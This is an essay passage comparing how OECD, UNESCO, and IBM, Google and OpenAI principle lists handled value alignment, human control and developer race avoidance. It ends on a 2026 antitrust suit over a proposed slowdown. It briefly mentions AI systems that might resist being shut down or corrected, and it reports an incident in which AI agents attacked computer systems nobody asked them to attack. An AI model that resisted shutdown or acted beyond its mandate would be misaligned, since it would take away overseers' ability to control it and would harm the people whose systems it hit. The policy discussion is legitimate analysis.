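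Metzinger's criticism of the long-term passage is only partly fair. In the op-ed he said that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", but the surviving paragraph does address them. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, quotes a more accurate complaint from Metzinger, that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had gone. Häggström adds that he and Metzinger prepared some text for the guidelines late in the process, but the group didn't use it.

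The draft may have made its passage on long-term risk harder to defend by grouping its examples together. Section 5.5 put self-improving AGI in the same sentence as conscious machines that might have rights. A member who found machine consciousness far-fetched had a reason to object to the whole passage, although a system doesn't need to be conscious to lose its alignment with human values. Footnote 76 keeps the examples together, so its remark that many consider them unrealistic applies to all of them.

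## What did governments and international bodies keep?

The OECD, G20 and UNESCO principles omit both value alignment in the Asilomar sense and any mention of the race between AI developers. The OECD and G20 texts also lack even a footnote on long-term risk like the one in the EU guidelines. All three kept human control, but mostly as oversight of individual systems. UNESCO kept more of it than the others, and the OECD added some of it in 2024, after governments had begun to discuss loss of control. Much of the reasoning behind these choices appears in a White House report from October 2016, three months before the Asilomar conference.

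### The White House view in 2016

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a survey of AI policy under President Obama rather than a list of principles. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, drew on five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comments.

The Council described the fear that AI would keep improving itself until it became a superintelligence that people could not understand or control, leaving them "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It added that this scenario had long been a subject of science fiction, and that many researchers instead expected intelligent systems to work as helpers and teammates.

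The Council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, so the government didn't need to know how likely the danger was. Those policies were to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to pay for research on more advanced AI.

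This works for some policies, such as funding safety research, but badly for race avoidance. Governments have a strong reason to restrain competition between developers if superintelligence could be catastrophic, but otherwise they would mostly want their own developers to win.

The argument also depends on there being plenty of time. The report's cover letter calls it very unlikely that machines will match people's general intelligence within 20 years, by 2036. But the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The Council considered such predictions highly uncertain and gave examples of past over-optimism, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years. Forecasters can also be too cautious. The report says progress since 2010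 had surprised AI experts, with the best error rate on an image recognition test falling from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015.

The Council wanted the government to watch for milestones on the way to general AI. One example was a system that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. The Council asked officials to follow progress in other countries, and companies to warn the government when a milestone was near. Such warnings are useful only if policy might have to change, so the Council evidently thought long-term concerns could become relevant.

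The report comes close to value alignment in one sentence of its summary, which calls for practitioners to ensure that the operation of AI systems "will remain consistent with human values and aspirations". Like Asilomar principle 10, this covers a system's behaviour over time, but it doesn't mention the system's goals. The Council also worried that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, which is a different risk of a developer race from cutting corners on safety.

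MIRI, a research non-profit, had worked on alignment for years. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls the White House report "very promising" and quotes the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. So even people who took superintelligence very seriously could welcome a report that kept it out of current policy, as long as research on it was funded. The OECD later made a similar division between current policy and long-term research.

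### Who drafted the OECD text

In May 2018, the OECD committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group to work out principles for AI. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft Recommendation, which it approved in March, and ministers adopted the text in May.

According to the OECD's list of participants, the group had 55 members. Delegations from countries or the European Commission accounted for 33, although some were academics. Business had four seats, trade unions and civil society organisations had two each, and the engineers' body IEEE had one. The other 13 members were invited experts. The AI HLEG, by contrast, met the member states' officials separately.

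Some members of the OECD group would have been familiar with the idea of AGI. The invited experts included Jack Clark of OpenAI, whose Charter is about AGI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind. The IEEE member was Konstantinos Karachalios, whose organisation had published two drafts with a chapter on superintelligence. Nobody in the group represented MIRI or the Future of Life Institute. The OECD's account of the drafting doesn't mention AGI, so it is unclear whether anyone proposed a passage about it.

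How the group organised its work may have mattered more than who took part. It had one subgroup on what AI is and another on the "AI system lifecycle", the stages from design to retirement. The abstract of *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the OECD's paper on the deliberations, describes two results, one on each topic. Drafters who follow one system through its lifecycle will find places for testing, transparency and oversight. They are less likely to think of a race between developers, or of a society that delegates too much to thousands of systems.

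Business groups influenced the Recommendation. USCIB, an association of American companies, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" it. A lobby group has reason to exaggerate its success to its members, but parts of the text fit the claim. The preamble calls for policy that preserves "economic incentives to innovate" and for turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This is close to the AI HLEG's hope for a European brand of AI, except that the Recommendation would have all countries compete on trust.

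Civil society had other priorities. According to EPIC (2018), Marc Rotenberg, a member of the expert group and president of EPIC, an American privacy organisation, urged OECD countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 200 experts and 50 non-governmental organisations had already endorsed. The Guidelines include a right to "human determination", meaning a final decision by a person, and an obligation to terminate an AI system if human control of it is no longer possible. The OECD's 2019 text includes the phrase "human determination", which may have come from the Guidelines, but not the obligation to terminate.

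### The nearest wording in each text

Value alignment and race avoidance count as absent from the OECD's principles rather than dropped, because the OECD doesn't name the Asilomar list as a source and no earlier OECD text covered these ideas. The table gives the closest passages.

| Idea | OECD and G20, 2019 | UNESCO, 2021 | OECD, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | AI actors should respect "human rights and democratic values" | AI actors should respect human rights and human dignity | AI actors should respect "democratic and human-centred values" |
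| Human control | "Capacity for human determination" | "The decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans" | "Human agency and oversight", and a clause on overriding systems |
| Developer race | General cooperation between governments | General cooperation between governments | Cooperation "between different AI actors" on risks |
| Weapons race | None | None, but AI should not make life and death decisions "as a rule" | None |

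In the first row, the duty is always on people and organisations. For example, an employer that uses AI to screen applicants must not discriminate against them. Under Asilomar principle 10, designers should instead make sure that the system itself has suitable goals. The two overlap, since a designer who cares about human rights will presumably try to avoid building a system that violates them, but the OECD text doesn't identify the system's goals as a separate problem.

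The G20 adopted the wording of the OECD's principles, which brought in governments outside the OECD. Russia had two members in the expert group and China had none, but both countries belong to the G20. The United States and China, whose competition worries people most, therefore both supported a list of AI principles in 2019 that had nothing about racing in it.

### From human determination to human oversight

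The OECD's 2019 Recommendation asks AI actors, the people who build or run a system, for "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination", appropriate to the context. Human control was thus fairly narrow in the OECD text from the start, because "human determination" is only an example of a safeguard these actors must provide. Taken alone, the phrase could mean that people decide what to delegate, as in Asilomar principle 16.

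In 2024, the OECD replaced the phrase with "human agency and oversight," according to Giardini and Fritz's (2024) comparison of the two versions in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*. The AI HLEG's first requirement has the same name. The new clause also mentions risks from misuse and unintended uses.

If a welfare office uses software to decide on 200 applications a day, an official who looks through the results and corrects obvious mistakes is providing oversight. If "determination" has its usual meaning, the official would have to make the decisions, with the software's results as advice. "Agency" may preserve some of this requirement, since it suggests that people act for themselves, but the OECD doesn't define it. Neither version gives the applicants or the public a say in whether the office should use such software.

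In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) explained why it wanted safeguards against misuse and mentioned human agency and oversight as one of them. It didn't explain why it dropped the word "determination". The drafters may have wanted terms that European lawmakers were already using. In this comparison's terms, the OECD renamed human control and probably narrowed it a little further.

In 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 experts to write a first draft, with the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as chair. Government representatives then negotiated the text, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. One of the text's ten principles is "Human oversight and determination", which combines the OECD's two terms.

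Under UNESCO's principle, people may choose to rely on AI because it is effective, but the decision to give up control remains theirs. This is close to Asilomar principle 16 but in some ways stricter, because people may cede control only "in limited contexts" and as a rule shouldn't cede life and death decisions. UNESCO also calls for "inclusive public oversight" as well as individual oversight, so its text addresses the choices of a whole society. The principle doesn't require a way to take control back, but UNESCO calls elsewhere in the text for "final human determination" when the effects of a decision are hard to reverse.

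UNESCO's text also has a sentence on the long term, which warns that AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency", with consequences for how people understand themselves. This is a concern about human dignity and identity, and a person could share it without thinking that AI might escape human control. UNESCO doesn't ask anyone to ensure that AI systems have the right goals.

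It is hard to tell why UNESCO kept more of the idea of human control. UNESCO's mandate covers culture, education and science, whereas the OECD deals mainly with economic policy, so UNESCO's drafters may have felt less need to protect innovation. The United States was also outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023. American negotiators might have objected to some of the wording, but this is speculation. The comparison does show that intergovernmental drafting doesn't always reduce human control to monitoring a particular system.

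### The OECD's clause on loss of control

The most important change for this history is in principle 1.4 of the OECD's 2024 text, which covers robustness, security and safety. It now requires mechanisms, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Giardini and Fritz list this as one of three new provisions; the other two concern false information.

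The OECD told its Council in the same report that it proposed the clause because governments and experts had been discussing the risk of "humans losing control over AI systems", one of the main subjects of the British AI summit in November 2023. Concern about loss of control therefore influenced the Recommendation. But the phrase about losing control appears only in the report, and someone who reads just the principle could think the clause is about ordinary product safety.

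The first of the three powers, override, replaces a system's decision with a person's. Repair goes further because it should also improve the next decision. Decommissioning ends the system's use altogether, and the word "safely" matters when a hospital or power grid has come to depend on it. In 2019 the principle required systems to work properly and not pose unreasonable safety risks. It also asked AI actors to trace what had happened and manage risks, but not to make sure that anyone could stop a system.

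But the OECD clause applies only if a system risks causing harm or behaves in an undesired way. Suppose a town lets software allocate school places, the software works as intended, and the residents later decide they want people to allocate the places instead. Asilomar principle 16 gives them that choice, but the OECD clause covers their case only if "undesired behaviour" includes doing a job well that people no longer want software to do.

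The clause also doesn't specify who must provide the mechanisms, which may be hard to settle. If a developer lets anyone download a model, it can stop running its own copy, but it can't decommission the copies on other people's computers. In the same revision, the OECD asks governments to consider supporting open-source tools, but it doesn't discuss how the two aims fit together.

The clause also doesn't address a system that tries to prevent its own shutdown, the case that worried Russell and the IEEE committee on superintelligence. The committee had asked designers to build systems that accept correction, whereas the OECD asks for the ability to correct them and leaves open how to get it. The clause could still be read to cover this case, since a switch the system can disable arguably isn't an adequate mechanism.

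### Where the OECD put value alignment

By 2023 an OECD expert group was discussing value alignment, but the OECD's principles did not include it. The *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) reports that many experts are concerned about whether increasingly general AI systems can be made safe and aligned with human values. According to the OECD (2024), the group's co-chairs were Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery. Russell and Rossi had helped organise the Asilomar conference, and Schönstein had been a member of the OECD's first expert group.

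The OECD's report to its Council describes the group's work more mildly. It focuses on generative AI and its implications for innovation, productivity, jobs and education, and mentions reducing risks only in general terms. Ministers who relied on this summary would not have learned that alignment was on the group's agenda.

The same report also uses "values-alignment" in another sense, for national guidelines and other measures that promote human rights. In one of its examples, Dutch public authorities must assess effects on fundamental rights before they use algorithms. In this sense, an authority aligns its use of AI with human rights law, which would make sense even for a very simple program.

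However, governments also commented on value alignment in nearly the Asilomar sense. In December 2023, the OECD sent its delegates a questionnaire about advanced AI. The delegates ranked governance and responsible use highest among the most important policy priorities, followed by the safety of people, the "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values" and data governance. The alignment wording covers the systems' objectives, which the Recommendation leaves out.

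These responses are weak evidence of what governments wanted, because few of them may have answered. Of the 46 countries that had adopted the principles, 17 answered a question about the opportunities of advanced AI and only seven answered one about its risks. Still, alignment appeared near the top of the priorities but not in the principles as revised five months later. The revision did add two provisions on disinformation, which respondents considered one of the main risks.

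One explanation is that the OECD planned only a limited revision. It had concluded that the Recommendation was "fit for purpose overall" but needed updates, and a principle on the goals of AI systems would have been a larger change than a clause on false information. Governments also knew some ways to respond to disinformation, but they could hardly tell a company how to align an advanced system while researchers were still working out how to do it.

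### Why governments promised no restraint

The OECD Recommendation treats competition mainly as something to encourage. It asks governments to invest in AI research and to adapt their rules to support "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". Many were already spending heavily. France had set aside €445 million for its AI research programme from 2018 to 2022, and the US government requested $1.8 billion for non-military AI research in 2023. It is clearly difficult to ask governments to speed up their AI industries and also to hold back.

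The OECD Council makes recommendations by agreement among its members, so a single determined government can block a clause. A country that leads in AI may refuse to give up its advantage, while one that is behind may suspect that a pause in development would make its disadvantage permanent.

A promise of restraint also depends more than most other principles on others doing the same. A government benefits from transparent AI in its own hospitals whatever its rivals do. But if it is the only one to restrain its developers, it may lose business and influence without making the world much safer.

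A small example shows how much trust holding back can require. Suppose two governments each gain 3 if both hold back, and neither gains anything if both race. If only one holds back, it loses 4 and the other gains 1. A government that thinks its rival will keep a promise to hold back with probability *p* can expect 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) from holding back and *p* from racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If a government could gain more than 3 by racing while its rival held back, even complete trust wouldn't be enough.

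The numbers are invented, but they show why inspections or penalties matter for this kind of promise. The OECD, G20 and UNESCO principles have no penalties, and nobody inspects AI laboratories under them. Governments could still adopt a sentence on restraint, but they would have little reason to believe one another.

This explains the lack of a promise to slow down better than the lack of anything like Asilomar principle 5, which is only that developers should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety standards. The OECD already favours common technical standards, and since 2024 it has asked AI actors to address risks partly through cooperation with one another. According to its report, this includes cooperation with suppliers, investors and users, so the drafters were probably thinking of companies that do business together more than of rivals. A sentence on rivals and safety standards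 would have fitted there without requiring any country to give up its lead, but perhaps nobody proposed one.

The OECD's omission of the weapons race has a simpler explanation. The organisation deals with economic and social policy, and its Recommendation builds on standards concerning privacy, digital security, consumers and business conduct. Governments were discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere, at the United Nations.

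### What the choices achieved

The best argument for the OECD's approach is how many governments accepted it. By May 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had adopted the principles. The EU and the Council of Europe also adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, and Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles for their national strategies. Fewer governments might have accepted a list that included superintelligence in 2019, when even the AI HLEG had difficulty agreeing on a footnote.

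Choosing human rights also avoided the problem of which values AI should follow, which the Asilomar list had left open. Most governments had already accepted human rights treaties and had courts and officials who knew how to apply them. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post that gives its authors' own views, adds that the OECD avoided the word "ethics" because values differ between cultures, and preferred terms such as fairness and transparency. But people disagree about fairness too, so the more specific terms only reduce the problem.

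The post also defends the focus on present systems, which it says makes the principles easier to act on. It contrasts "tangible AI risks", such as cyberattacks and violations of privacy, with "hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD studies in other ways. But even with AGI left out, governments answering the questionnaire said their main difficulty was turning such general principles into practical measures.

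Research is a reasonable first step for handling uncertain risks, as the White House had proposed, because an expert group can consider a scenario without 47 governments having to agree that it is realistic. But the group's conclusions don't automatically reach the principles. A ministry that compares its national strategy with the OECD list will check for transparency and accountability, but nothing on the list would prompt it to consider value alignment.

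Which risks count as tangible and which as hypothetical can also change. In 2019 the OECD left out loss of control because it seemed too hypothetical. By 2024 the OECD considered the risk serious enough to add a clause, but only after a summit on AI safety prompted it to. Some governments told the OECD that the principles might not be sufficient for advanced AI, and one asked for more work on whether they were effective against the risks of the most capable systems.

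The OECD has no general revision of its Recommendation planned for the near future. The version it published in 2026 still has the wording of the May 2024 revision. The OECD must report on whether the text remains relevant by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. In the meantime, it has turned to a toolkit that helps governments apply the existing principles. The toolkit includes a self-assessment tool that countries can use to evaluate their "alignment", by which the OECD means how well their policies match its principles.

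## What did value alignment mean in company lists?

Value alignment was one of five focus areas in the 2018 version of IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for people who design and build AI products. IBM used the term to mean that a product should fit its users' norms and values, which differs from the Asilomar meaning. Google, Microsoft and the Partnership on AI didn't use the term in their lists. OpenAI used it in a promise not to race, but to describe a rival project rather than an AI system.

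### A hotel assistant and its guests

IBM's other four focus areas were accountability, explainability, fairness and user data rights. The web version of the guide has a page for each. The basic rule on the *Value alignment* page is that designers should align AI "with the norms and values of your user group". They should start by considering the culture they are designing for, with help from academics and policymakers if possible. Then they should work with design researchers to find out what users value, and use a worksheet called an Ethics Canvas to try to match the AI's actions to those values.

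IBM's running example is a voice assistant for hotel rooms. The assistant has to listen constantly for its wake word, so the team explains this to guests and deletes the audio every five seconds. Hotels around the world will use the assistant, so the team also consults linguists to help it speak guests' languages and respect their customs.

Asilomar principle 10 applies to fewer systems than IBM's guideline, but it requires assurance about their goals as well as their behaviour. IBM asks for "consideration" of values in any AI product, and none of the hotel team's steps concerns the assistant's goal. If the hotel chain had told the assistant to sell as much room service as possible, it could delete its recordings on time and speak perfect Portuguese while still talking guests into ordering more than they wanted.

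IBM's sense of the term probably comes more from IEEE than from Asilomar. The page quotes IEEE on community norms, including the question "But whose norms?" These norms are the subject of IEEE's chapter on embedding values. IBM also credits Francesca Rossi in the guide. She had wanted Asilomar's principle 10 to cover more systems, so it is unlikely that everyone involved had misunderstood that principle.

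The user-norms sense is as practical as IEEE's approach, but it has a weakness that IBM itself points out. A news feed tailored to a reader's political beliefs serves that reader's values but still gives a distorted picture of events. IBM tells teams to ask which group's values their AI expresses and why, but leaves the answer to them.

### IBM's later lists

By the 2022 edition, IBM had renamed the focus area "Align with norms and values". In its summary, IBM no longer refers to the user group and instead asks designers to be sensitive to many cultures' norms, "not just your own". In the introduction, IBM calls for AI aligned with the values of "the society or community it affects". This would include people who never use the system, such as job applicants whose CVs it sorts. The idea was somewhat broader under its new name, but it still didn't cover a system's goals.

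The same edition presents five "pillars of trustworthy AI": explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. Value alignment isn't among them. A few pages later, IBM lists a free software toolkit for each pillar, but none for norms and values. The toolkits explain a model's decisions, check it for bias, defend it against attacks, document it and protect personal data.

This is the best support so far for Thilo Hagendorff's suggestion that guidelines favour problems that have technical fixes, though it doesn't show whether the pillars or the toolkits came first. Either way, a company whose business customers wanted tools they could install had little to offer them under the heading of value alignment.

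The term did not disappear from IBM altogether. *What is AI ethics?* (Clark and Kosinski, 2021), an explainer that IBM updated in April 2026, includes it in a list of twelve example issues, between moral agency and accountability. But IBM's official Principles for Trust and Transparency, which also date from 2018, never contained it. The first principle says that AI should augment human intelligence, and the other two concern data ownership and transparency. Value alignment was therefore advice to IBM's design teams more than a commitment by the company.

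Others have since used the term about as broadly. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) uses it to mean that AI systems behave consistently with "human values, ethical principles and societal norms". But it also links value alignment to red lines that AI must never cross, a stricter demand than anything in IBM's guide.

### Human control at the Partnership, Google and Microsoft

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, four months before the Asilomar conference. Its tenets call for people to be able to understand how AI systems operate, but they have no clause on human control and don't mention a race between developers. The closest passage is a promise to create "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers", which could exist even while their employers compete to release a model first.

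*The Ethics of AI Ethics* presents the Partnership as the prime example of an association whose members can point to their membership whenever someone demands regulation. Some members may have used it that way, but the tenets were also an early attempt to get competitors to discuss safety together, which race avoidance requires.

Google published its principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon. The statement that Google's AI technologies "will be subject to appropriate human direction and control" is the strongest on human control in these early company lists. It appears under accountability, beside the right to feedback, explanations and appeal. "Direction" suggests that people set the goals, as in Asilomar principle 16, but "appropriate" lets Google decide how much control a product needs. The principles don't mention an AI race.

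Microsoft's six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Accountability here means that people should be accountable for AI systems. This is weaker than control, because a manager can be accountable for a system that nobody can stop. Microsoft later added a goal of "human oversight and control" to its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that turn the principles into requirements for its engineers. Someone who read only the six principles would therefore underestimate what the company asks of its staff.

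Hagendorff's table of 21 guidelines confirms most of this. Among the lists from Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and the Partnership, only Google's is marked for human oversight, control and auditing, and none is marked for human autonomy. Hagendorff also found that the Montréal Declaration was the only one of the 21 guidelines to address democratic control of AI. The company lists are about how a firm should build its products, and a firm selling AI has little reason to ask whether a society should hand a task to AI at all.

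### What Google removed in 2025

Google's 2018 principles ended with four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything that goes against international law and human rights. Google deleted this list in February 2025. The new version has three headings, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and in it Google promises to respect "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

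Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018, and that there was now a global competition for AI leadership in which democracies should lead. They called on companies, governments and organisations that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security.

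Hassabis had signed the Asilomar list, which presents competition between developers as a reason for more care and opposes a race in autonomous weapons. In 2025 Google gave competition as a reason for new principles that left out its promise on weapons. Google links competition between developers to the weapons race through national security, and a company that sells to democratic governments will find it hard to separate the two.

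Google also narrowed its wording on human control, from "human direction and control" to "appropriate human oversight". Under the new wording, this oversight, together with due diligence and feedback, should "align with user goals, social responsibility" and the principles of international law. Google thus adopted alignment with users about seven years after IBM.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

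OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the exception among the company texts. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

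This promise goes further than the cooperation on safety in Asilomar principle 5. According to the Charter, it would typically apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

The Charter uses "value-aligned" oddly, to describe an organisation. It doesn't define the term, but presumably it means that the other project should want AGI to benefit everyone, as OpenAI did. Good intentions alone wouldn't make the project's AI safe, which may be why OpenAI added "safety-conscious". The Charter also commits OpenAI to the research needed to make AGI safe, so OpenAI was concerned with the Asilomar problem but described it in different words.

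The promise would have been easy to avoid. Even if OpenAI thought a rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, it would still have to believe that the rival was ahead and had good values, and OpenAI would be the only judge of both. People at companies in a close race tend to think well of their own chances and distrust the other side. The Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. If several developers reason this way, they create the race the Charter warns about.

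The Charter doesn't include human control. Hagendorff still marked it as covering human oversight, control and auditing, perhaps because OpenAI pledged to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. But that pledge concerns OpenAI's own power over AGI, and doesn't let anyone else refuse or revoke that power.

### From the Charter to five new principles

OpenAI still relied on the promise in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it, together with the cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that the company's structure gave it the right incentives.

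On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new list, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which names democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains no promise to stop competing and no mention of a "value-aligned" project. Euronews (2026) compared the new list with the old one the next day and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

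That is accurate, but part of the race-avoidance idea survives under resilience. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the old clause in one respect, since it could apply when OpenAI is ahead, but it is also much vaguer. It has no trigger like the two-year estimate, and a forecast, "we expect there will be periods", replaces the Charter's "we commit".

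Altman promises in his text to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't explain why this clause is gone. According to Euronews, he compared AGI on his personal blog to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. This view may help explain the removal, because under the Charter's clause two leading developers could become one. OpenAI also had far more to lose by stepping aside in 2026 than in 2018, when it was a non-profit research laboratory with no product like ChatGPT.

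Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, saw a similar shift in OpenAI's mission statement. The version in its tax filings used to refer to AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the newer one omits "safely". Fortune (2026) reports that Ebrahim considers this evidence that OpenAI is giving up safety for profit. The wording alone is weak evidence, because the mission in the 2018 Charter, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, didn't include "safely" either. Leaving the promise out of the new principles is a more substantial change.

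The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the company had not publicly withdrawn it. But in the public policy agenda it published that month, OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as the ones that shape its work. The clause therefore counts as dropped from OpenAI's current list.

| Text | Nearest passage on human control | Nearest passage on a developer race |
|---|---|---|
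| Partnership on AI, 2016 | People should be able to understand AI systems | Cooperation and trust among scientists and engineers |
| Google, 2018 | "Appropriate human direction and control" | None |
| Microsoft, 2018 | People should be accountable for AI systems | None |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | None | A promise to stop competing with a suitable rival that is close to AGI |
| IBM's guide, 2022 | Hotel guests can switch the assistant off at any time | None |
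| Google, 2025 | "Appropriate human oversight" | None |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Democratic processes for key decisions about AI | Periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |

OpenAI's 2026 principle on democratization comes closer to human control than anything in its Charter. Altman wants key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes, not just AI laboratories. Those decisions could include whether to delegate a task to AI, although his main concern is that a few companies could end up with too much power.

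### Where the ideas went instead

Since 2023 the leading developers have addressed alignment and control mainly in frontier safety frameworks, rather than in short lists of values. Several of them promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish these frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. IEEE's superintelligence committee raised this problem in 2016, but neither version of Google's principles mentions it.

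A model constitution describes the values and behaviour that a developer wants its models to have, and the developer uses it in training. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives high priority to Claude not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. These texts are close to the Asilomar sense of value alignment because they cover a model's values as well as how it treats its users. They can't provide the assurance that principle 10 requires, because a model may not turn out as described.

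Race avoidance changed more in the move. Under the Charter, a rival's progress was a reason for OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its own safety requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would do so openly and only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

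### Why a promise not to race may be illegal

In September 2026 several AI companies came close to endorsing race avoidance in public, and within a week they faced a lawsuit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, but warned that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

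The legal problem is section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers who share a method for detecting deception in their models both get safer products and keep competing. But if they agree that neither will release a better model before June, their customers have to wait, and the law is meant to prevent that sort of agreement. Many useful measures fall between these two cases. For example, a common standard that requires three months of tests is meant to improve safety, but it also delays every release.

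A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe structures. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

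Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. According to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them, and that an agreement among the chief rivals to progress more slowly would make subscriptions worth less. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. At Asilomar the statement would have been an argument for race avoidance, but the plaintiffs use it as evidence of a conspiracy.

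The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret minutes. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which the plaintiffs take as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, which they take as proof of intent. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, then confirmed the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

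The case has an obvious weakness, because rivals don't break section 1 by wanting or even doing the same thing unless they agreed to do it, and joint work on safety isn't necessarily an agreement to slow down. But the suit could discourage race avoidance even if it fails. A principle list is also a public statement, and a company lawyer who has read the complaint will hesitate to approve a promise of restraint between competitors. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a rival, on terms to be settled "in case-by-case agreements", would be especially awkward to defend.

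An antitrust exemption for AI companies looks unlikely. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. When AI companies asked for a broad exemption, the Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging", or protecting their position from newcomers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

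Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a planned collaboration in advance. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, antitrust law is a serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown but a much smaller one to Asilomar principle 5.

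Antitrust law also can't explain why a company makes no promise of its own. The plaintiffs don't object if each company decides for itself to slow down. In 2018 Google or Microsoft could have pledged, without asking anyone's permission, never to shorten safety tests to beat a competitor. Neither did, and the more likely reason is that such a pledge costs money if competitors don't follow.

Anthropic has since introduced measures that Amodei (2026) describes as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage on the most burdensome of them, a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was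 three months, the delay removed about half of that lead.

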